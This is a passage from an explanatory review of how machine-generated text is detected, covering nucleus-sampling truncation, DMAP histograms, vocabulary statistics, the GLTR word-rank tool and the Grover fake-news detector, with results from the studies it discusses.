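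A generator that never uses these words loses much of what makes a passage specific. A person who writes that a minister "bristled" at a question may have chosen the word because nothing more common would fit. If "bristled" is outside the nucleus, a model has to use another word, such as "responded". Garcés Arias and colleagues call the lost region the truncation blind spot. They attribute it to people choosing words to suit their meaning, while truncation removes words by probability and so excludes rare but apt words along with rare and absurd ones.

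### From tokens to whole passages

At the measured rate for *p* = 0.95, a human passage of 100 tokens has a probability of about $0.961^{100}$, or 0.019, of staying inside the nucleus, with a range of 0.009 to 0.031 from the rate's confidence interval. This is close to the earlier estimate of 0.017, which assumed a calibrated model with a nucleus mass of 0.96.

The value of *p* affects the probability that a human passage contains no token outside the nucleus much more than the type of writing does. For 100 tokens at *p* = 0.95, that probability is 0.010 for news and 0.028 for fiction. Using the average rate, it is 0.0002 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.45 at *p* = 0.99. At *p* = 0.99, it takes about 500 tokens to bring the probability down to 0.02. These figures assume every writer has the same rate of outside tokens, and differences between writers would make the true probabilities higher.

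They also assume that the detector has access to the generator. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared the sets of allowed tokens across different sizes of the same model, dividing the number of tokens that two sets share by the number that appear in either. At *p* = 0.95, the average overlap was 0.475 for GPT-2 and 0.417 for Qwen 2. The measure gives a token at the edge of the nucleus the same weight as the most likely word, so two models can agree on most of the probability and still have a low overlap. But a test that looks for single tokens outside the nucleus depends on where the edge falls, so even a closely related model would wrongly place some of the generator's words outside.

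### Why the rates are below 1 − *p*

If the nucleus held exactly 0.9 of the probability and the model were calibrated, 10% of human tokens would fall outside it. The nucleus holds more than that, which leaves only about 8% of the probability in the tail, and the measured rate is 8.0% to 9.2%. At *p* = 0.95, the tail holds about 4% of the probability, and 3.9% of human tokens fall in it. The extra probability in the nucleus therefore accounts for essentially the whole gap, and people used the tail about as often as the models predicted.

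This agreement could hide errors that cancel out. The region beyond 0.95 includes both plausible words just past the cutoff and tens of thousands of tokens that hardly anyone would write. If people use the plausible words more often than the model predicts, and the implausible ones less often, the total can still be correct.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that people use words outside the nucleus more often than language models predict. They ran OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters over 10,000 English Wikipedia sentences, about 246,000 predictions in all. At *p* = 0.9, the actual word fell outside the nucleus more than 10% of the time, even though the nucleus usually holds more than 90% of the probability. The gap between the predicted and actual rates was largest where the model was most confident, and slightly larger in bigger models.

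The models put nearly all the probability on a few function words, while people used a wider range, so some of the human choices fell outside the nucleus. Top-k sampling with *k* = 10 seldom removes function words because it always keeps ten candidates, but a nucleus can shrink to one. The results may also differ from those of Garcés Arias and colleagues because the texts were single sentences, averaging about 25 tokens, and a model has little context for the first few words of each. The other study used longer passages and mostly newer models.

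### DMAP, a map of where words fall

To test whether people also avoid the extreme tail, Kempton and colleagues developed DMAP, which covers the whole distribution instead of one cutoff. It uses the line from 0 to 1 described earlier, on which the possible next tokens lie in order of likelihood, and turns each token in the text into a random point on that token's stretch. A language model called the evaluator supplies the probabilities. In the cat example, "mat" covers 0 to 0.42, "floor" covers 0.42 to 0.63, "roof" covers 0.92 to 0.96 and "treaty" covers 0.99 to 1. If the writer chose "roof", the point falls at random between 0.92 and 0.96.

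DMAP places a point on a line for every token, then draws a histogram of the points with 40 equal bins. A height of 1 means that the text's tokens fall in that part of the distribution exactly as often as the evaluator predicts.

For most of their plots, Kempton and colleagues spread each token evenly over its stretch of the line instead of picking a random point within it. They also give more weight, up to a limit, to positions where the next token is uncertain, because a token with a probability of 0.995 covers nearly the whole line and its position gives almost no information. Because of this weighting, the height of the last bins shows the direction of an error but can't be read directly as an exclusion rate.

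Pure sampling from the evaluator spreads the points evenly, so the histogram is flat. With top-p sampling at *p* = 0.9, the nucleus in the cat example ends at 0.92, so the height is 1/0.92, or about 1.09, up to that point and zero beyond it. The nucleus ends at a slightly different place at each position, usually just past *p*, so the combined histogram is flat up to *p* and then falls steeply. A small amount remains near 1, from positions where one token is almost certain and the nucleus covers nearly the whole line.

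Other settings change the shape of the histogram. With *k* = 50, it is flat for roughly the first half and then declines gradually, because 50 tokens may hold nearly all of the probability in one context and much less in another. A temperature of 0.8 produces a smooth slope. One can also apply the claimed settings to the evaluator before computing the histogram. If the text came from that model at those settings, the histogram becomes flat again, and a chi-squared test can measure any departure from flatness.

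Kempton and colleagues drew each plot from 300 texts of about 300 tokens each. A 40-bin histogram of only 200 tokens is mostly noise, and the shapes become recognizable at around 2,000 tokens. A rough version of the shape is visible at 200 tokens with five wider bins. DMAP is therefore better suited to describing a collection of texts than to judging one essay.

#### Human, base-model and chat-model text

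For most comparisons the evaluator was OPT-125m, the smallest OPT model. The histogram of human news articles is higher towards the unlikely end, meaning that people choose surprising words more often than OPT-125m predicts. But it drops sharply in roughly the last 5% of the model's probability mass, because people seldom use the tokens there. This drop is the second reason why human exclusion rates can be below 1 − *p*, and it matters most at settings such as 0.95 and 0.99, which cut off little except the extreme tail.

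The drop is much smaller with more modern evaluators. This fits the finding that the exclusion rates of the five mostly newer models match the probability in their tails. The smaller drop also weakens the original case for truncation in newer models, though truncation still removes the writer's rarer words.

Pure samples from Mistral 7B, a base model, also look surprising to OPT-125m, so using surprising words is not specific to humans. Kempton and Burrell had earlier proved that pure sampling from a model is the only way to maximize the sum of a text's entropy and its average log-probability under that model. If a second model has at least as much entropy, its text must have a lower average log-probability under the first model than the first model's own text does. The theorem is about log-probability, not position on the line, so it only suggests that the histogram will lean towards the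 tail. Pairs of Llama, Mistral and Falcon base models gave the same result in practice.

By contrast, text from two instruction-tuned models, Mistral Instruct and ChatGPT, uses the most likely tokens more often than OPT-125m predicts, which Kempton and colleagues call head bias. Truncation could cause head bias, since removing the tail raises the share of the remaining tokens, but so could training that makes a model more confident. The steep fall at *p* would distinguish the two causes, but it shows up clearly only when the model evaluating the text also generated it, and outsiders cannot see ChatGPT's full probabilities. Kempton and colleagues also fine-tuned small models, and their results point to training data as one source of head bias.

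### Vocabulary across large collections

Calculating exclusion rates requires a model's probabilities, but a shortage of rare words should also show up in plain word counts. In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021), Meister and Cotterell tested which statistical patterns of human language also appear in generated text. They trained several types of model on English Wikipedia, generated a million texts from each by pure sampling, top-p sampling and a random form of beam search, and compared these with a million real texts that the models had not been trained on.

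The main measure is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. For the best model, a transformer with 205 million parameters, the gap between its word-frequency curve and that of human text was 0.004 under pure sampling and 0.029 under top-p sampling. Truncation therefore moved word frequencies away from the human pattern, although the difference was small in absolute terms. The comparison covers only the 10,000 most frequent words, so it cannot detect a loss of rarer words.

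Vocabulary growth gave the opposite result. The number of different words in a text grows roughly as its length raised to some power below 1. That power was 0.841 in both the real articles and the top-p samples, but 0.861 in the pure samples, which introduced new words too quickly. Holtzman and colleagues likewise found that pure samples from GPT-2 slightly overuse rare words. So top-p sampling corrects an excess of rare words as well as creating a shortage, and which effect is larger depends on the model and the measure.

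Text length and the proportions of common function words and symbols stayed close to the human pattern under both pure and top-p sampling. Beam search distorted them badly, with a gap of 0.48 for length, compared with 0.03 for the other two methods. Vocabulary growth moved further from the human pattern as documents got longer for every model and sampling method, including pure sampling.

Studies of newer models mostly find a shortage of rare words. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared human and machine text in nine datasets and fitted separate word-frequency slopes to the core vocabulary and to the rarer words. The slope for rarer words was steeper in the machine text in every dataset, which indicates less variety in specialized terms. In the core vocabulary, machine text was more varied in eight of the nine. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated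 Text* (2026) also found steeper slopes in machine text, with or without the words that occur only once, so misspellings are an unlikely cause. The human and machine curves were very similar for single words and differed more clearly for phrases.

A text can be varied and still contain no rare words, because a writer can avoid repetition by switching between common synonyms. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), 120 machine texts scored 43.0 on the number of different words in a moving window, compared with 38.5 for 240 human texts. The machine texts also repeated words at close range less than half as much.

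Text generated without top-p sampling can also lack rare words. *GRAFT* (2026) examines a continuous diffusion language model, which gradually turns random noise into a whole passage instead of drawing one token after another. The model's text had a word-frequency slope of 1.23, compared with 0.99 for human text from the same source, so it overused common words and underused rare ones. It also contained about twice as many non-words as the human text. Perplexity under GPT-2 can hide the shortage of rare words or even improve because of it, since rare words have low probabilities. A steep slope in text of unknown origin is therefore weak evidence of top-p sampling.

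### Does the missing tail explain detection?

An exclusion rate establishes a mismatch between what people write and what a truncated generator can write. It does not establish that detectors use this mismatch, since the two kinds of text may differ in other ways too. Garcés Arias and colleagues looked for the connection by training simple classifiers on two properties of a text. One is predictability, its average log-probability per token under OPT-2.7B, a reference model. The other is lexical diversity,

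$$\text{diversity} = 100 \times \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}},$$

which is 100 when no sequence of two, three or four tokens ever repeats. Human texts averaged 94 on this scale. Their average predictability was −2.73, equivalent to a perplexity of about 15.

Neither property measures whether a token lies outside the nucleus, but the classifiers still had an average AUROC of about 0.97 across six open models, three collections and 59 decoding settings. Texts that were more predictable or less diverse were more likely to be machine-written. The next table compares the classifiers' results with the exclusion rates.

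| Setting | Human tokens excluded (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, *p* = 0.6 | 28.7 | 0.978 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.8 | 15.6 | 0.961 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 8.0 | 0.949 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 3.9 | 0.935 |
| Top-k, *k* = 1 | 49.5 | 0.988 |
| Top-k, *k* = 10 | 18.1 | 0.929 |
| Top-k, *k* = 50 | 8.1 | 0.955 |

Within top-p sampling, text is harder to detect when the setting excludes fewer human tokens, as the missing-tail explanation predicts. The effect is modest, since the exclusion rate falls by a factor of seven between *p* = 0.6 and 0.95 while AUROC falls only from 0.978 to 0.935. The relationship does not hold across the two sampling methods. Text from top-k sampling at *k* = 10 is slightly harder to detect than text from top-p sampling at *p* = 0.95, even though the top-k setting excludes over four times as many human tokens. It is also harder to detect than text from top-k sampling at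 *k* = 50. A detector that could check the nucleus directly would be almost perfect on 256-token passages at *p* = 0.95, because at the measured exclusion rate only about 1 in 26,000 human passages would stay inside the nucleus. The classifiers perform far worse than that, so they seem to rely more on the general predictability of the text than on the empty tail.

Results for text sampled without truncation give some support to the blind-spot explanation. Sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged, produced some of the lowest detection scores in the study. On news, a logistic regression reached an AUROC of only 0.53 for Falcon 2 and 0.62 for GPT2-XL. These are among the ten lowest results, so they don't show what is typical. Some contrastive search settings scored as low, even though that method, which trades off likelihood against repetition, also favors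 likely tokens.

#### Samplers with a probability floor

The revised paper includes a more direct test, in which the model stays the same and only the truncation rule changes. Hewitt and colleagues had proposed two rules that drop tokens below a minimum probability instead of cutting at a cumulative probability. Epsilon sampling uses a fixed minimum, while eta sampling lowers it when probability is spread over many plausible words. The table shows how these rules changed the exclusion rate and the AUROC of a random forest classifier, relative to top-p sampling at 0.9.

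| Rule | GPT2-XL: excluded (%) | GPT2-XL: change in AUROC | Qwen2-7B: excluded (%) | Qwen2-7B: change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 9.2 | – | 9.2 | – |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 9.7 | +0.075 | 6.5 | −0.066 |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 6.1 | +0.011 | 4.1 | −0.139 |
| Eta, 0.002 | 8.9 | +0.028 | 6.9 | −0.046 |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 7.0 | −0.030 | 5.3 | −0.113 |

For Qwen2-7B, every reduction in the exclusion rate made the text harder to detect, and the largest reduction had the largest effect. The results for GPT2-XL were less consistent. The rule with the lowest exclusion rate made text slightly easier for the random forest to detect but much harder for a logistic regression, whose AUROC fell by 0.105. The Qwen result is the study's best evidence that allowing more of the words people use makes text harder to detect. But it does not isolate the effect of the missing tail, because a lower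 floor also makes the average token less predictable, and predictability is one of the two things the classifier measures. Garcés Arias and colleagues conclude that probability floors reduce the blind spot but do not eliminate it, since they still select words by probability alone.

#### Model differences and chat models

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, attributed detectability mainly to truncation settings and little to the model. The revision gives the model a larger role. The average AUROC was 0.993 for Llama 3.1 and 0.945 for Falcon 2 over the same range of settings. Mamba and RWKV, two model families that do not use the transformer architecture, were considerably easier to detect than transformers of similar size. Larger models were slightly harder to detect in the pooled data, but within individual families the effect of size was statistically significant only for GPT-2.

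The difference between human and machine text carries over from one model to another. A random forest trained only on GPT2-XL text reached an average AUROC of 0.949 on text from five newer models, almost the same as the 0.950 reached by classifiers trained on each of those models. This could reflect shared truncation, since all the generators used the same decoding methods, or habits that the models learned from similar training data.

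Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested two chat models that are now more than two years old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Classifiers using the same two properties reached AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.989 and wrongly flagged 8% to 11% of human texts. These AUROCs are higher than those for open models under top-p sampling at any setting in the study. The experiment did not control how either company trained its model or chose its tokens, and it did not compare the chat models with untuned versions under identical settings, so it does not show that truncation caused the high scores.

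## GLTR: showing readers how predictable each word is

The classifiers in the last section reduced each passage to two numbers. GLTR instead colors every word by rank, which lets a reader see how predictable each one is. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) presented it as an aid for readers without technical training. The name is short for Giant Language model Test Room and is pronounced "glitter".

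Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR on the assumption that most systems write fluent text by picking from a limited set of high-probability words, while people draw on a wider range. In *Visual forensics to detect fake text*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school, Strobelt explains that mistakes used to give machine text away, but now "highly probable (and somewhat boring) words" do.

### Three tests for each word

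GLTR runs a text through a detection model, which need not be the generator. At each position the model supplies a next-token distribution, and the tool computes three quantities from it. These are the probability of the word that actually comes next, the rank of that word in the vocabulary, and the entropy of the distribution,

$$-\sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{text so far}) \log P(w \mid \text{text so far}).$$

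A word's probability and rank indicate whether it comes from the top of the model's distribution. Entropy depends only on the preceding text and is low when the model is almost certain of the next word. Low entropy may mean that the preceding text is the kind the model would write.

In the earlier example, suppose a writer continues "The cat sat on the" with "roof". The word has probability 0.04 and rank 6, and the entropy is 1.63 (using natural logarithms). If the writer continues "The cat sat on the sofa and licked its" with "leg", the probability is 0.02, the rank is 3 and the entropy is only 0.34. "Leg" has the better rank even though it is the more surprising choice.

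By default, GLTR colors a word green if it is among the model's top 10 candidates, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. "Roof" and "leg" would both be green. Another overlay shades each word by the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely word. This ratio is about 0.10 for "roof" and 0.02 for "leg". Three histograms above the text summarize the colors, these ratios and the entropies. Hovering over a word shows the model's top five predictions.

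The public version used two detection models, the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides. For BERT, the tool hid each word in turn and supplied up to 30 words of context on either side.

### Reading a passage

Gehrmann and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a passage generated by the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), which OpenAI had not yet released. The prompt was the made-up news item about unicorns in the Andes that Holtzman and colleagues also used. When the smallest GPT-2 ranked the words in the passage, most were green or yellow, a few were red and none were purple. Many of the words had high probability, and the entropy of the model's predictions was often low.

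A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple. Strobelt and Gehrmann report in their online introduction to the tool that the informative parts of a text are almost always red or purple, because surprising words carry its message. This fits the later finding that truncation excludes content words much more often than function words.

The GLTR paper also examines an article by Heliograf, a *Washington Post* system that writes up local sports results and elections. Nearly everything except the names of players and teams was green or yellow. GLTR colors words by how predictable they are, whoever wrote them, so a routine match report that a person wrote in stock phrases would probably look similar.

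Another GLTR example, text that GPT-2 generated from its top 40 predictions, came out entirely green and yellow. If the same model generates and ranks the text, no word can rank below 40th, so none can fall outside the yellow range, which extends to 100th.

### Validation on six sources

To test whether these features separate human from machine text in general, Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources. The human sources were children's books, *New York Times* articles, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*. The machine sources were GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 with top-k sampling with k = 40, and Heliograf.

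They trained logistic regressions, which are simple classifiers, on two human and two machine sources and tested them on the remaining two. They repeated this for every combination, so each test used kinds of text absent from training. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a bag of words, meaning the words a document contains, regardless of order.

| Feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.63 ± 0.11 |
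| Average probability, GPT-2 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |
| Rank buckets, GPT-2 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Average probability, BERT | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Rank buckets, BERT | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

The rank buckets, the shares of words in each of four rank ranges, did best and varied least between tests. Average probability did well on some pairs of sources and badly on others. The buckets worked almost as well with BERT, which had not generated any of the texts, as with GPT-2.

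Human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as machine texts did. Under BERT the ratio was 1.67. In the fitted classifier, words outside the top 100 raised the odds that a text was human (odds ratio 5.32), and words that the model ranked first lowered them (0.09). People also chose low-ranked words where the entropy was low, that is, where the model gave most of the probability to a few other words.

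None of the GPT-2 samples came from top-p (nucleus) sampling, so the validation does not test it. A temperature of 0.7 makes unlikely words rarer but does not remove them. In the first cat example, it would reduce the combined probability of "roof", "moon" and "treaty" from 0.08 to about 0.03. Top-k sampling at 40 does remove a tail, but it cuts at a fixed rank, which suits a test based on ranks. The validation is therefore evidence that favoring likely words leaves a visible trace.

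### The student study

Gehrmann and colleagues then tested whether the colors help people spot generated text, using 35 volunteers from a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the overlay and then five with it, and had 90 seconds to decide which were real. Each set contained two GPT-2 passages at a temperature of 0.7, one Heliograf report and two passages from the *New York Times*.

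Students' accuracy at telling real texts from generated ones rose from 54.2% without the overlay to 72.3% with it. Without the overlay, they judged 56% of the texts to be real, although only 40% were. They trusted texts from Heliograf more often than texts from GPT-2 (68.6% against 51.4%). After the study, 42.1% of the students said the interface had made them more accurate.

The improvement is large, but the study's design leaves its cause uncertain. Gehrmann and colleagues assigned texts to the two rounds at random, which rules out easier texts as the explanation. However, every student used the overlay in the second round, after a short tutorial, so practice and the tutorial may have contributed. Chance is also a misleading baseline, because three in five texts were machine-written. A student who called every text fake would have scored 60%, better than the students did unaided.

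The students also noticed patterns unrelated to rare words. In the unicorn passage, GPT-2 kept repeating the name Pérez and never wrote "he". Heliograf wrote sentences with parallel structure.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, notes that with GLTR it is much easier to flag a text as very likely synthetic than to be confident that it is not. The white-box test for outside words has the opposite limitation, since it can rule out a generator but never prove that the generator wrote the text. A purple word in GLTR proves nothing, because the detection model may rank words quite differently from the generator.

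### A re-test on web text

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, repeated the rank test on far more text and included top-p sampling. For each of three settings, they generated 250,000 training passages with GPT-2 Large and paired them with 250,000 excerpts of human web text. They gave the model one word of human text to start from and cut the passages to 192 tokens. They ranked the words with the same model that had generated the machine passages, which should make detection easier than in GLTR's public version.

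Their four buckets held words ranked first, second to fifth, sixth to 100th, and beyond 100th. They also tried 50 buckets of 1,000 ranks each. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression on each set of buckets.

| Setting | Four buckets | 50 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Pure sampling | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The four-bucket scores are close to guessing, compared with 0.87 in the original validation. Ippolito and colleagues think the human text is the likely reason. They used text from the same distribution of web pages as GPT-2's training data, while the GLTR validation used children's books, newspapers and scientific abstracts. The vocabulary of a *Nature* abstract is unusual on the web, so a model trained on web pages will rank those words low. Some of the difference that Gehrmann and colleagues measured may therefore have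 been between genres rather than between human and machine writing.

#### Why rank buckets can miss the nucleus

Top-p sampling adds another difficulty, because the size of the nucleus varies with context. Ippolito and colleagues found that at *p* = 0.96 the nucleus held more than 500 words on average, so a generator can often pick words ranked far below 100th. After "The", the nucleus is much larger than that, and the sampler can pick a purple word. After "licked its" in the cat example, the nucleus at 0.96 holds only "paws" and "fur". "Leg" is in the tail, so the sampler cannot pick it, but it shares a bucket with "fur", which the sampler can pick.

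Words outside the nucleus are thus scattered over several buckets, each of which also contains words from inside the nucleus. Since the outside words make up only about 4% of human tokens, removing them changes the counts by a few words in a 192-token passage. Differences in topic and style can easily obscure a change of that size. The 50 buckets do not help, since the first covers the top 1,000 words. DMAP avoids the problem by using cumulative probability instead of rank.

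GPT-2's errors may make the truncation even harder to see. The model produces too many unlikely words, and truncation removes some of the excess, so top-p text can contain about as many low-ranked words as human text does, but none from the tail.

#### A puzzle in the top-k result

Neither explanation accounts for the score of 0.52 on top-k text. At *k* = 40 the generator cannot produce a token ranked beyond 100th, so the last of the four buckets should be empty for every machine passage. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that 5.6% of human tokens rank beyond 100th. Even if the rate for web text were only 2%, about 98% of human passages of 192 tokens would contain at least one such token, and a classifier that used this bucket would have an AUROC of about 0.99.

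The low score looks even stranger because the 50 buckets scored 0.76 on the same text, presumably because human passages sometimes contain words ranked beyond 1,000th and top-k passages do not. Those words also fall in the last of the four buckets, so the four buckets should have worked at least as well. Ippolito and colleagues may have made an error in computing the ranks or fitting the four-bucket regression. If so, their scores for top-p text may also understate what the buckets can do. Either way, the original validation is flawed because it confused genre with authorship.

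### Later use and tests on newer models

The GLTR demonstration had 30,000 page views in its first month. Strobelt and Gehrmann write that the tool handles only one text at a time and that its users must know the language well to judge whether an uncommon word makes sense. They add that someone could avoid detection by varying the sampling settings, though they expected this to produce worse text. Ippolito and colleagues doubted that GLTR's colors would stay useful as generators improved. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of detection methods, describes it as highly probable that untrained readers would struggle more with text from newer models.

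Later tests mostly replaced the human reader with an automatic score based on the ranks. In *RAID*, a benchmark of text from 11 models in eight genres, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call GLTR a standard baseline. Their version uses the smallest GPT-2 and a cutoff at rank 10. They set a threshold for each genre so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. The table shows the share of machine texts from open models that it caught.

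| Decoding | Base models (%) | Chat models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 99.6 | 89.8 |
| Pure sampling | 44.5 | 83.9 |
| Greedy, repetition penalty | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| Pure sampling, repetition penalty | 0.5 | 38.3 |

For base models, the detection rate depends almost entirely on the decoding method. The detector flags nearly all greedy text, but pure sampling more than halves that rate. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of words already in the text, which pushes the generator towards less likely ones. With pure sampling and this penalty together, the detector flagged the output a tenth as often as human writing.

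GLTR caught 83.9% of chat models' text even under pure sampling, which leaves the tail intact, so truncation cannot be the reason. Training seems to have concentrated these models' probability on words that GPT-2 also ranks highly, much like the head bias that Kempton and colleagues saw in instruction-tuned models. Among closed models, GLTR caught 81.4% of ChatGPT's texts but only 53.7% of GPT-4's. RAID contains no top-p text, so it does not test nucleus sampling.

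Editing weakens the signal. Replacing words with synonyms in the RAID texts cut the overall detection rate from 62.6% to 31.2%, and paraphrasing them with a model cut it to 47.2%. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) found GLTR more resilient, since paraphrasing ten ChatGPT papers changed none of its verdicts, but that is a very small sample. In the same study, GLTR reached only 65% accuracy on Spanish texts, and that required adjusting the threshold.

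A model's edits to a person's draft are also hard to detect. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* (2023) ran sample texts through the public demonstration. Text that ChatGPT wrote from scratch stood out from human text, but human text that ChatGPT had polished did not, because the share of top-ranked words stayed close to the human level.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, measured this on academic writing polished by five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. They computed the ranks with Llama 2, a much stronger model than GPT-2. The GLTR features had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.81. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged. On balanced data, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, and GLTR scored lower than this in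 four of the 15 combinations of model and field. Classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained on the same kind of text scored above 0.96.

Even so, rank remains a useful, simple signal. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) tested a detector that averages the logarithm of each word's rank instead of sorting ranks into buckets. Its AUROC averaged 0.76 over five test datasets, compared with 0.70 for Binoculars, a much later method. *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same score and GLTR's entropy test as baselines for Chinese text from nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Across the detectors it compared, text from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was particularly hard to identify.

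## Grover: detecting fake news with the model that wrote it

GLTR and the re-tests of it passed word ranks to a simple classifier. Zellers and colleagues instead trained the generator, Grover, to label articles as human-written or machine-written. They found that Grover recognized its own articles better than any other detector they tried, and the missing-tail argument comes from their attempt to explain this.

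### The generator

Grover writes whole news articles. It follows the design of GPT-2 but treats an article as a set of fields: the website, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. During training, it learned to produce a randomly chosen group of an article's fields from the rest, so it can write a body to fit a headline or a headline to fit a body. The team trained it on RealNews, a collection of news articles published up to March 2019 and taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The model comes in three sizes: Grover-Base (124 million parameters), Grover-Large (355 million) and Grover-Mega (1.5 billion). Training the largest took two weeks and cost about $25,000.

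The team used top-p sampling because in early experiments it produced better text than top-k sampling, and the text was harder to detect. Paid raters scored articles from Grover-Mega at *p* = 0.96 on a scale from 1 to 3. Grover's versions of mainstream news scored lower than the real articles. But when Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that raters might have responded more to the style of a reputable newspaper than to the content.

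### Training and testing the detectors

Zellers and colleagues turned Grover into a detector by adding a marker at the end of each article and passing the model's internal state at that point to one further layer, which outputs "human" or "machine". They then trained the network on labeled articles. The detector has to learn whatever separates the two sets of articles without being given the value of *p*, and it does not calculate a nucleus or count the tokens outside it.

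Grover's competitors were GPT-2 and BERT, each in two sizes, and fastText, a much simpler classifier based on which words and short phrases a text contains. GPT-2 reads from left to right, as Grover does, while BERT reads in both directions. BERT received extra training on RealNews before the test, and GPT-2 did not.

All the articles dated from April 2019, after Grover's training data ended, because a real detector has to judge new articles. Grover wrote bodies for 10,000 of them from their headlines and other fields, and another 10,000 served as the human-written examples. The detectors trained on 5,000 articles of each kind, leaving 2,000 articles for validation and 8,000 for the final test. No article was longer than 1,024 tokens.

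In the unpaired test, the detector classifies a single article as human or machine. In the paired test, it is given a human article and a machine article with the same headline, date and authors, and has to pick the machine one. For each combination of detector and generator, the team tried *p* = 0.9, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 1, and reported results at the value where the detector did worst in validation. The results therefore assume an opponent who chooses the best of these settings against each detector. The table gives unpaired accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

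| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Text from Grover-Mega (%) | Text from Grover-Large (%) | Text from Grover-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1,500 | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover-Large | 355 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT-Large | 340 | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover-Base | 124 | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124 | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
| BERT-Base | 110 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
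| fastText | 11 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

Grover-Mega labeled 91.6% of articles correctly when it had written the machine articles itself, compared with about 70% for the best GPT-2 and BERT detectors. But Grover-Mega is more than four times as large as any of those competitors. Among detectors with around 350 million parameters, Grover led by 9 to 12 percentage points on Grover-Mega's text, and among the small ones it led by about 4. More than half of the widely quoted gap may therefore come from size.

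The version in the conference proceedings has different accuracies, including the 92.0% for Grover-Mega and 73.1% for BERT-Large given in the paper's abstract. With 8,000 test articles, chance would change an accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so the five-point change for BERT-Large must have another cause, such as a new training run. Differences of a few points between detectors therefore deserve little weight.

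A Grover detector is about 90% accurate on text from a Grover model of its own size, over 98% on text from a smaller one, and less than 81% on text from a larger one. An opponent with a larger model than the defender's therefore has a clear advantage. On the easier paired test, Grover-Mega scored 98.8% on its own text. Zellers and colleagues conclude that it is hard to calibrate the detectors' scores so that one threshold suits all articles.

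Someone defending a news platform would rarely have 5,000 articles from an attacker's model. The team therefore tested weak supervision, replacing all but a few of the training articles from the attacker's model, Grover-Mega, with text from the smaller Grover-Base or Grover-Large. They picked *p* at random between 0.9 and 1 for each replacement article because the defender would not know the attacker's setting. With between 16 and 256 Grover-Mega articles, adding Grover-Large articles raised accuracy from around 50% to around 78%. As the share of Grover-Mega articles grew, accuracy approached 92%.

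### The double bind

Zellers and colleagues argue that pure sampling leaves one kind of trace in the text, and that truncation reduces that trace but leaves another.

The trace of pure sampling comes from exposure bias. In training, a language model always predicts the next token of a human text. When it generates, it predicts from its own output, which contains mistakes absent from its training data, and it may then make more of them. To look for this effect, the team computed Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in the body of human articles, purely sampled articles, and articles sampled at *p* = 0.96. Perplexity was higher for purely sampled articles than for human ones, and the gap widened further into the text. At *p* = 0.96, perplexity was lower and grew less. But truncated sampling never picks tokens from the tail, and the chance that a human text of *n* tokens also has none,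 $p^n$, shrinks with every token. Both traces thus become easier to detect in longer articles.

Later measurements confirm the drift. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reports that the entropy of GPT-2's predictions rose as it generated more words, while a perfectly calibrated model's would have stayed flat. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average surprise at human text stayed level or fell slightly with position, but the entropy of their predictions kept rising when they read their own text, so length alone is not the cause.

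Nor does a larger model cure the drift. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a text goes off course once the generator produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token after training on *m* tokens is

$$C_{\alpha}\, m^{1/\alpha - 1},$$

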